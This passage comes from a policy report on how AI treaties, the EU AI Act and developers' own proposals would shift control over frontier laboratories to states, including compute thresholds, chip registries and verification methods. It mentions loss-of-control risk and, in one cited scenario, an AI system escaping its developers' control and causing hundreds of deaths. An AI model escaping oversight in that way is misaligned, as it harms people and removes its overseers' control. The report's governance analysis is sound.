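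The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Commission can ask for documents and information (article 91). If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary (article 92). It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (article 93). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (article 101). A developer with an annual turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

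This is rule-setting and monitoring backed by a strong sanction. It is not licensing, because a developer does not need the Commission's approval before launching a model in Europe. The difference may shrink in practice, since few companies would want to launch a model that a dissatisfied regulator could order withdrawn a month later.

The act has two gaps that matter for a treaty. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, or research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company that trained a very dangerous model and kept it in-house might largely escape. It also has limited force abroad, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and the Commission's leverage over them comes from controlling access to European customers, which a developer can give up. The Commission could not stop OpenAI from training an unsafe model in Texas, though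 it could punish the company for selling that model in Germany.

### What the developers are asking for

Some developers now want the state to have more power over them than it has claimed. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that Washington regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory testing by outsiders, and the government could block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. These powers would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, an understandable concern given that the president had publicly called his company "radical left" four months earlier.

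By 30 November, Amodei wanted the government's power to extend to training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's), speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block releases, training or even internal use. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Amodei prefers this kind of control to a cap on compute. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, for which he gives no values, and a company could not pass one without matching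 improvements in safety.

This would be licensing in almost every sense, covering training as well as release. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he does not think self-regulation is enough, because one company that refused to comply could endanger everyone.

Hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan relies on standards agreed among companies and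 gives governments no specific role. The plan also leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI wants to track capability partly by "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. This makes the checking harder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's because its internal code produces them. Competitors who agreed to limit their own products might also need protection from antitrust law, which only the government can give. OpenAI's plan could therefore require a lot of state involvement, though it hardly mentions the state.

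Some people close to the Trump administration have rejected Amodei's plan. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that dominant companies shape their industry's regulation to suit themselves. In an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, he argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while developers of the many small custom models that businesses now use cannot.

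This is a weak objection to the proposal as written, because Amodei wants the law to apply only to frontier companies. A firm that adapts a small model for an insurer would be exempt. Sacks would have a better case if he worried about the next company trying to reach the frontier. That company would face the whole burden while its established rivals advised the agency on where to set the thresholds. But a company seeking regulatory capture would normally ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits, and Amodei asks for neither. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that states should remain free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from liability.

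Mowshowitz, an AI policy blogger who thinks the laboratories are far too complacent, has nearly the opposite worry. He supports the principles but doubts that the assessments and audits would constrain developers much. Developers could game the risk reports, he argues, and he accuses Anthropic of already writing one safety document to satisfy California's transparency law and another that it actually follows. He also says that evaluators inside laboratories have not received the full access that the companies promised. If he is right, a licensing law might appear to transfer a lot of control while leaving most decisions with the developers.

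None of this is law yet. Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject. The Business Times reports that public concern and Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely.

### How much would a treaty add?

A treaty would add different amounts to different powers.

| Existing power | Degree today | Decision it reaches | What a treaty could add |
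|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on a named model | Licensing, case by case | Who may use a finished model | A common standard, and a duty to apply it |
| US procurement rules | Rule-setting, through contracts | The terms on which the government buys | Very little |
| Defense Production Act | Monitoring in 2023; something near custody threatened in 2026 | Reports to the state, and perhaps supply | A lasting duty to collect reports |
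| Pre-release previews and the White House Accord | Weak monitoring, by consent | Testing and release | A legal duty to give access |
| Federal shareholdings | Ownership, not yet in frontier developers | Depends on the rights attached | Probably nothing |
| EU AI Act | Rule-setting and monitoring, with power to withdraw a model | Sale in the EU | Influence over training elsewhere |

Training is the biggest gap in states' existing control. The US government and the EU can both force a model off the market, but neither has a clear standing power to refuse a company permission to train one. A treaty limiting large training runs would therefore give states control over a decision that American developers now largely make. A treaty requiring safety tests before release would add much less state control, especially in Europe. China starts from a different position because it already requires providers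 of many public AI services to register with the authorities.

A treaty could also make existing control more predictable. The Commerce Department imposed the Fable 5 order within days of the model's release and dropped it after private talks. If a treaty had set the test that a model must pass, other governments could have asked why the department stopped applying it. Developers might prefer this to the present system, even though it restricted them more, because they would know the standard in advance and a president would find it harder to use safety rules against a company he disliked.

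The constitutional limits in the Pentagon case would survive a treaty. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957) a plurality of the Supreme Court held that an international agreement cannot free the government from the Constitution's restraints. A treaty therefore could not remove Anthropic's right to criticise the government, and McBride and Thierer have less reason to fear that foreign pressure could erode the First Amendment. The limits from section 3252 are less secure, because Congress could pass a broader statute to carry out a treaty.

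A treaty would also add less state control if Congress acts first. A law based on Amodei's five principles would give Washington a veto over training, so a later treaty with the same content would give it no new power over American developers. European governments would gain much more from that treaty. They can block a finished American model but have no say in whether anyone trains it, and a treaty would let them hold Washington to its promise to stop a dangerous training run.

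## What would the proposed treaties require of private developers?

None of the main proposals for an AI treaty would bind companies directly. Depending on the proposal, a developer's government could do anything from asking it to publish its safety procedures to ordering it to switch off its chips. The degree of state control depends mostly on whether anyone can refuse the developer permission to proceed.

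### Openness and testing

Governments have put forward the mildest texts. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes the call's demand that companies develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. Under the call, governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members would explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

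The Call is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no UN agency and sets no thresholds. Its wording also doesn't require a model to pass the tests. Under a law that followed that wording, a developer could test a model, tell the evaluators that it helps amateurs design a pathogen, and release it anyway. Such a law would only monitor developers. The proposed institution would add little control, because states that met after a model crossed a threshold would still have to decide whether to act.

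Most of the leading developers are also based in countries whose governments did not endorse the Call. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it at its launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not, and The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) lists India, Japan and South Korea as absent too. The signatories could make testing a condition of selling to their citizens, but like the EU they would have little power over a model that an American laboratory kept in-house.

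Britain soon made a proposal of its own. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's presidency of the G20 group of large economies next year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
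- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Openness and expert checks are both forms of monitoring. Public confidence is too vague to imply any particular degree of control. The guardrail on intervention could go much further, depending on who must be able to intervene. The compact would be setting a rule for developers if it required them to keep a working off switch. If governments must be able to intervene, they would need a legal power to interrupt a company's work, which the announcement does not propose.

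For now, Burnham is asking companies to be transparent and to work with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It is unclear whether the compact would be a treaty, because G20 leaders usually issue political declarations, which parliaments do not have to turn into law.

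### Permission to train or release

Researchers' proposals go further because they would let the state withhold approval. Belfield expects advance approval of training runs to develop over time, and he also describes a "release gate" for high-risk models. Independent testers would examine a model, and a regulator could then authorise its release or require more tests, safeguards or training. Unlike under the Call, a bad result could delay a model's release. The state would have the power to license both training and release.

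Belfield's security rules could indirectly increase the state's involvement with developers. Developers would first tell the government how they protect their model weights, and later have to meet fixed standards. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels. When Belfield was writing, no company met the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. He expects that companies aiming for the top two levels, which are meant to resist foreign states, may need help from their own country's intelligence agencies. A developer could therefore depend on those agencies to operate even if it kept all its formal powers over its models.

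Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional" treaty, so called because dangerous development would have to pause only if tests went badly. It would cover public and private developers, and ideally military models as well as civilian ones. National AI safety institutes, the government testing bodies that several countries have set up, would choose a compute threshold. A developer training above it would face several duties:

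- It would let the institutes evaluate the model at intervals during training, with access to some or all of its inner workings.
- Accredited private auditors would check its security and its management of risk.
- It might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level.

Scholefield and colleagues do not choose a number for the threshold, and the proposals they review range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Belfield puts GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, at about 2×10^21. With a threshold at the low end, a university department might need the institutes' attention for work that was routine years ago, while one at the high end would cover roughly the models that the EU already treats as a systemic risk.

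The treaty also leaves unclear whether a developer may continue training when an institute is unsure if a model is safe. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and states must ensure a pause if the institutes determine that it does. Often an institute will be unable to reach either conclusion, and Britain's institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. If training may continue until an institute finds an unacceptable risk, the treaty amounts to monitoring with an emergency stop. If the developer must convince the institute first, it amounts to licensing, and a cautious institute could hold up a model for years without finding anything wrong with it.

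*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, recommends a treaty that would set out shared aims and procedures and leave obligations on firms to later protocols. States could sign each protocol separately, so a government could join the convention without changing anything for its developers.

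The change would come with a protocol on AI safety, which sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk. Systems in the lowest tier need no common rules. Systems of "manageable" risk need licences, which national authorities could issue under global standards. Those standards might include outside safety evaluations and strong protection against theft of the model's weights. Everyone involved in developing or using such a system would need a licence. Taken literally, this rule would cover a hospital that used one to read scans as well as the company that trained it.

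### Limits that nobody may cross

Under the CIGI protocol, private developers could not apply to develop systems in the two upper risk tiers. Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run systems of "tolerable" risk, and no one could develop those of "unacceptable" risk until safety methods improved. A council of states would set the boundaries between tiers, with advice from a scientific commission.

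In the scenarios Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe, few models would need to move to the joint laboratory if AI advanced slowly and safety research went well. If AI advanced quickly and nobody could reliably control it, many of the most advanced systems would be off limits to both companies and individual governments. They also recommend that regulators rely on the most conservative risk estimates when scientists disagree. Disagreement is likely because the science of testing models is young, so this rule would push models whose risk is disputed into the higher tiers. A developer that needed only a licence when its government signed the protocol could therefore later lose its frontier business under the same protocol.

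The strictest text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The drafters admit that they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A new International Superintelligence Agency would run the treaty. Several of its articles would reach companies:

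- Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer's government must report to the agency in advance and supply all the training code. The agency can refuse a run if its staff do not get enough access to the data, and can pause one that shows worrying behaviour. If it does not reply within 30 days the run may go ahead, but it can give itself more time.
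- Article V gives states 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into sites that the agency monitors.
- Article VI has the agency track new AI chips from the factory onwards. A factory that it cannot monitor must stop making them.
- Article VII lets the agency restrict how fast chips run or communicate, and requires owners to switch off any whose use it cannot verify.
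- Article VIII restricts research that would make frontier models more capable or AI chips more efficient. The agency decides which of this research to ban and which only to monitor. A ban extends to funding, teaching and publishing.
- Article X cancels contract terms that stop employees from reporting violations.
- Article XIII lets the agency test models trained within the limits, but a government gets no access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees.

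These limits would end frontier development as companies now practise it. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2×10^25 operations, or twenty times the cap. Companies could still run their existing models in monitored data centres, and could train small models. An executive council of 15 states could vote by a two-thirds majority to allow larger training runs for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

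The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. Sixteen H100s running continuously at their rated speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so the owner of a smaller, unmonitored cluster could not easily exceed the training limit. But the same chips would pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week. A small company could therefore reach that threshold on unmonitored hardware, and its government would have to learn of the run in some other way.

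Much of the control would pass to the agency, and the developer's home state would lose some too. A government could not approve a run that the agency had refused, and it could not avoid the cap by taking over a company, because the ban also covers runs by states. If delay posed a security risk, the agency's director-general could immediately lower the training limits for 30 days.

One sentence in article I could still be read as requiring state ownership, because it provides that "only Parties" may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The parties are states, so read literally, the sentence would require every company to hand over such chips. That reading conflicts with the rest of the draft, since article IV refers to training by "any entity" within a state's jurisdiction and article XIII refers to the owners of models. The drafters probably meant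 to exclude countries that refuse to join, but a real treaty would need to make this clear. Otherwise a government that wanted to seize private data centres could claim that the treaty required it to.

### Chips as leverage

Control over chips can also make reluctant companies and governments accept the other rules. Under Belfield's domestic scheme, a government might refuse to let a company accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run unless it accepted oversight. This would work like a license to hold the chips rather than to use them.

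Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same pressure to states that the International AI Agency had not certified. Part of the burden would fall on companies that had done nothing wrong. For example, a careful developer in the United Arab Emirates could lose access to new chips because its government had not passed a suitable law. Belfield expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent such limits.

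The agreement would begin with a register of who holds advanced chips. He thinks reports from Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough at first. Later chips might need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working at full speed. Whoever issued the certificates could cripple a developer's data centre remotely, without a court order or a site visit. If a government held that power, it would amount to very strong licensing but not custody, because the government could stop everything a company did with its chips but could not choose what the company did instead.

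### How much control would move?

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What a developer would have to do | Who would decide | Degree of state control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Nobody | Test models before release and admit evaluators | Each government | Monitoring, where a state legislates |
| Manchester Compact | Not settled; aimed at G20 members | Disclose risks, report incidents, accept checks | Not settled | Monitoring, or more if governments must be able to step in |
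| Belfield's regulation, agency and chip agreement | States | Seek approval for large training runs and risky releases | National regulators, under the agency's standards | Licensing |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | States, including the US and China | Accept tests during training and pause if the risk is unacceptable | National AI safety institutes | Monitoring with a power to stop, or licensing |
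| CIGI framework convention and safety protocol | States that join the protocol | Hold a licence; give up the riskiest systems | A council of states, with national licensing bodies | None to licensing, then exclusion |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | States | Stay under the training cap and keep chips at monitored sites | The international agency | Licensing under the cap; closure above it |

How much control a treaty gives states over developers depends on what a government can do when a developer's answer is unsatisfactory. A transparency rule can work even if the government can do nothing, because it only gives the government a right to information. An approval rule requires an official who can refuse, so it creates a licensing system even if the treaty never uses that word. A hard cap on training requires no licences, but governments must be able to detect and stop training runs that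 exceed it.

Officials who can close a project have a severe but narrow power, because ending one training run does not give them the right to direct the next. This power could become custody of the model if they kept its partly trained weights. Article IV of the draft treaty requires a state to halt any forbidden run it discovers, but does not specify who then holds the weights.

None of the six proposals clearly requires a government to take custody or ownership of a developer. The CIGI protocol comes closest. It would give the riskiest work to a joint laboratory, leaving the companies privately owned but with less to do. Belfield separately favours a public-private project among American allies, but his licensing rules do not depend on it. The companies would keep most of their revenue, although Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest a further protocol on sharing the gains from AI, which could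 include taxes.

The proposals also let states largely choose how to comply. A government that joined the conditional treaty could rely on an existing regulator, create a new one or nationalise its developers, provided that it could enforce a pause. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is the most prescriptive, since it requires each state to have a domestic agency that penalises banned research. It also obliges states to "prohibit and prevent" development towards superintelligence, which looks much closer to a duty to achieve a result than to a duty of due diligence. If a company cheated, the executive council could require the company's home state to give up AI hardware, and other members could, as a last resort, attack data centres. A government facing those penalties might well take more control of developers than the text requires.

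### The American refusal

The United States, which has the most frontier developers, has rejected global AI rules. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He repeated his opposition to global regulation at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Chinese President Xi Jinping called at the same summit for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks.

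The stronger proposals can have little effect for now. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. Belfield's chip agreement relies on American export controls. The draft superintelligence treaty would deny chips to countries that stayed out and allow military action against them as a last resort. Such measures are hard to imagine against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

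Trump objects to foreign constraint, but he has been willing to use state power over AI companies at home, including Anthropic. His refusal therefore does not protect developers from state control. It does mean that a global treaty is unlikely to be the cause if American developers lose control to the state in the near future.

Washington has accepted one small international commitment. After Xi's visit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Tribune points out that they have no shared definition of an incident, so neither side knows when it should use the channel. The agreement places no requirements on companies. But US officials cannot warn Beijing about an accident that an American lab has not disclosed, so if they took the channel seriously, they would soon want developers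 to report such accidents to them.

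## Would checking compliance put officials inside the laboratories?

A treaty capping training runs is only worth signing if each government can tell whether the others are complying. Most verification methods start at data centres, and some don't need any access to the developer's own offices. How much access inspectors must have depends on the rule. Counting chips can show that a company lacked the hardware for a forbidden run, but checking that a model passed a safety test may require running the model.

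Two reports cover most of the ways to check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon dozens of methods could be ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, groups methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle catch a violation on its own. Three layers use equipment: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The inspected party could be a company or a government, and the inspector could work for a government or an outside body.

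### What each method reveals

| Method | Who is checked | What the checker learns | What the state or agency holds | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owners and makers of AI chips | Who has how many chips, and where | A list | Possible within a year |
| Data-centre declarations | Cloud companies and developers | Ownership of large clusters, and what they ran | Records, perhaps encrypted | Ownership reports possible now; private ways to check use need research |
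| On-site inspection | Whoever runs the site | Number and identity of chips | Photographs and inventory records | In use for export controls |
| Devices on or beside chips | Site operators and developers | Anything from power use to the code itself | Readings, and in some designs the power to switch chips off | Mostly research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Employees | Whether the company's declarations are true | Testimony | Possible now |

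A chip registry would work much like a vehicle register, with owners updating the entry whenever a chip changed hands. New chips would be easier to register because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, but millions of older chips are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them. A regulator would therefore start out knowing which company to ask about most chips, but not where the chips were.

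American export officials already inspect some sites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes inspectors comparing the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the owner's records. Foreign data centres that buy American chips under one special authorisation must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The paper also discusses a method that would give an owner a day or two to send a randomly chosen chip to the nearest American embassy. Officials would check it and send it back. In this unusual case the state would briefly hold a company's property.

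Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply, and a fast reply means the chip must be nearby. Nvidia is developing a version of this. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check on exported chips.

Other devices would record what chips do. One design puts an AI chip and a small secure processor in a sealed box, where the processor can log the chip's work or limit which other chips it connects to. Some designs would also stop the chip from working unless its permission was regularly renewed, like the certificates in Belfield's chip agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest two safeguards against abuse of the power to withhold permission. Several parties could have to approve any shutdown, or the inspector could see every renewal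 without being able to veto it. The second safeguard would leave the inspector monitoring chips rather than licensing them.

Interviews and whistleblowing need no new technology. Employees could see part of what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly, giving anyone who spotted a false statement a safe way to report it. These methods depend on large teams, because a secret is harder to keep among hundreds of people. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues warn that the methods will weaken if AI does more of the work of building AI.

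### Finding a run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a treaty covers every training run above 10^26 operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second on paper, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. If each delivers an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run needs:

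- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so one with 29,000 would draw about 29. They find that satellite images can reliably identify data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. This finding rests on a single open study and assumes that nobody is hiding the site, but the example site would draw nearly three times that threshold. They cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. That was probably an undercount, but an international agency could manage a list of even several thousand sites.

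The building that houses a lab's chips may well belong to a cloud company. Anthropic, for example, trains on chips from Amazon and Google. Inspectors would then visit the cloud company first, and it could show them the hardware and how many chips each customer had rented. A customer that had rented 29,000 chips for 100 days would stand out in those records before anyone asked to see its code. Avellar and Grunewald list audits of this kind, but nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

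Rental records show only that a customer could have trained a large model. The chips might have spent those 100 days answering questions from the customer's own users. Training and running a model are hard to tell apart from outside because both consist largely of basic arithmetic. Both reports therefore discuss "compute accounting", in which the operator accounts for enough of its chip time to show that too little is left for a forbidden run.

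In this example, the operator might prove that two million of the 2.9 million chip-days went on running finished models. The other 900,000 could supply about 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the limit. Inspectors would have to carry that remainder into the next period's accounts, because a training run can last longer than 100 days.

If the treaty allowed large training runs only under conditions such as safety tests, the developer would declare each run and inspectors would check the declaration. They could do this by repeating small, randomly chosen pieces of the training and comparing the results, which would require the developer's code, its data and saved copies of the partly trained model. Checking conditions would therefore bring inspectors closer to the developer's most valuable secrets than checking a cap, which can be done mostly at the data centre.

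### The assumption that states are already involved

Scher and Thiergart assume throughout their report that governments will play a large part in AI development, so the report is not evidence that verification leads to state control. They imagine "the major AI development projects of the future to be state-involved efforts". This assumption is part of their threat model. They ask how Washington and Beijing could check each other, so they assume that the cheat might be a government willing to spend billions of dollars on breaking the agreement.

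Scher and Thiergart's appendix sketches some futures that could make such checks necessary, which they call plausible but not necessarily the most likely. In one, the United States and China each merge their AI companies into a national project because they expect AI to have enormous economic and military effects. An AI system then escapes its developers' control and causes hundreds of deaths. The two governments agree to limit training only after this, so the treaty cannot have caused the mergers.

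The premise affects which checks they favour. Against a hostile state, they want to track every AI chip from the factory onwards. Where a government is only regulating its own companies, they think watching data centres may be enough. Treating their strictest measures as the minimum for every AI treaty therefore means accepting their assumption about who might cheat.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals, including both of these reports. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations. Their list does not include state ownership of developers. This is only weak evidence that a treaty wouldn't require it, since they catalogue technical measures and leave open who would run the system.

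### What could still lead to custody

A government might take charge of a laboratory to protect secrets from inspectors. Scher and Thiergart think that model weights and designs could become as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. A government that agreed would be unlikely to let a private company decide which foreigners could visit. It would want its own officers to choose what visitors saw and which employees they met. The company might still own its models and decide what to train, but it would no longer control access to its buildings.

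Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy too. A competitor could learn little from a chip count beyond how fast a developer is expanding, but code would reveal methods that took the developer years to work out. Anyone who stole the weights would have the product itself. Cloud companies also hold the data of customers unconnected to frontier AI. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI data centres apart from other computing and from military sites, so that inspectors are less likely to come across unrelated secrets.

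Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so countries should be able to disclose the locations of data centres. They also say that, in past agreements, governments worried more about leaks that threatened security than about leaks of trade secrets. That is less reassuring for AI, because a leak of a frontier model's weights could both threaten security and expose trade secrets.

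Rivals' distrust of companies pushes governments towards closer monitoring. Beijing has little reason to believe a declaration just because OpenAI signed it. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could expect a host government to notice violations on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, and to report them. If it didn't, the others could take its silence as a sign of complicity. A host government would therefore want to know what its developers were doing, and might decide to approve large training runs in advance. Government custody would do little more to reassure Beijing, since it distrusts Washington too.

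States are most likely to gain real custody of models through the protection of weights. Inspectors who want to know how a model is used must first know where every copy of it is. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few heavily guarded sites, with security that would stop even the developer from moving them unnoticed. A state could achieve this by setting a security standard and inspecting sites for compliance. But if developers needed help from intelligence agencies, as Belfield thinks they might, the government could end up supplying the guards and vetting the staff. It would then have considerable practical power over who used the model, regardless of who legally owned it.

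### Checks that reveal less

Several methods would let inspectors check compliance without exposing much else. The simplest is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a group of about 128 can run a model that answers text questions. Inspectors could check the cabling and install cameras without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready within a year with existing equipment. The limits would have a commercial cost, because they might be too tight for models that handle images or video. New training methods could also make them less effective.

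Another method requires inspectors to see the code only briefly. An inspector watches the company run an approved task and records how much power the chips draw. After that, the inspector monitors only the power and asks to see the code again if the pattern changes.

Checking a declared training run is harder, because the inspector has to test the developer's own material. Baker and colleagues propose doing this in small "trusted clusters". The inspectors would supply and operate the computers, while the developer's side would supervise them and control everything that left the building. The cluster would receive code and weights and release little more than a verdict. The inspectors would briefly have the developer's secrets on their machines, but could not take them away or use the model for anything else. Nobody has built a cluster like this to verify a treaty.

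Compliance checks may eventually run on the chips themselves. Confidential Computing, a security feature in some recent chips, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Current versions are probably not secure enough to withstand a hostile state. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

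Newer proposals are at an even earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a coded fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using software to check a developer's code for banned research, so that no inspector would need to read it.

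Most of these methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors with more access can often make up for immature technology, for example by reading the code themselves. An early treaty could therefore be much more intrusive than the same treaty signed several years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

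### Inspectors who are not officials

Inspectors need not work for the developer's government. They could work for an international agency, as nuclear inspectors do, or for an accredited private auditor, although the United States has no accreditation scheme for auditors of chip exports. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. Developers would have less reason to suspect a neutral inspector of stealing secrets for a rival, but a new international body would take time to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services.

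In nuclear arms control, the host country's representatives accompany foreign inspectors throughout their visits. A similar rule for AI would put some of the host country's officials in the laboratories as escorts. The host country would also need legal power to make companies admit inspectors, as it does for treaty inspections of private chemical plants, and in the United States constitutional limits on searches would apply. This power would let the state monitor companies, but not license them or take custody of their AI systems.

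Governments may have to rely on outsiders anyway, because they lack the staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, already struggles to carry out its checks. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough, and recommend methods that companies and accredited auditors could largely carry out.

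## Would a joint international laboratory replace private developers?

A joint international laboratory, a research organisation that several states run together to build advanced AI, could take over the most advanced work entirely, as the CIGI protocol proposes for its "tolerable" tier, or it could compete with private developers. One of the main arguments for such a laboratory is that compliance would be simpler to check if no one else were allowed to do the dangerous work. Inspectors would look for anyone else doing it, and would not have to judge what each company intended. The argument for a monopoly dates from the first attempt to control nuclear energy, 80 years ago.

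### The atomic monopoly of 1946

In early 1946, a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of a government-owned power company, chaired the board, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory, was its physicist. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, do all the mining, and own and run every plant that could make bomb material.

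The board had concluded that inspection alone would fail. A reactor that makes plutonium can serve a power company or a bomb programme, so inspectors would have to judge its owner's intentions. If the Authority alone could lawfully run such reactors, anyone else who built one would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose. The board also thought that an agency which only policed others would soon know too little to recognise new dangers, so the Authority would do its own research, even on explosives.

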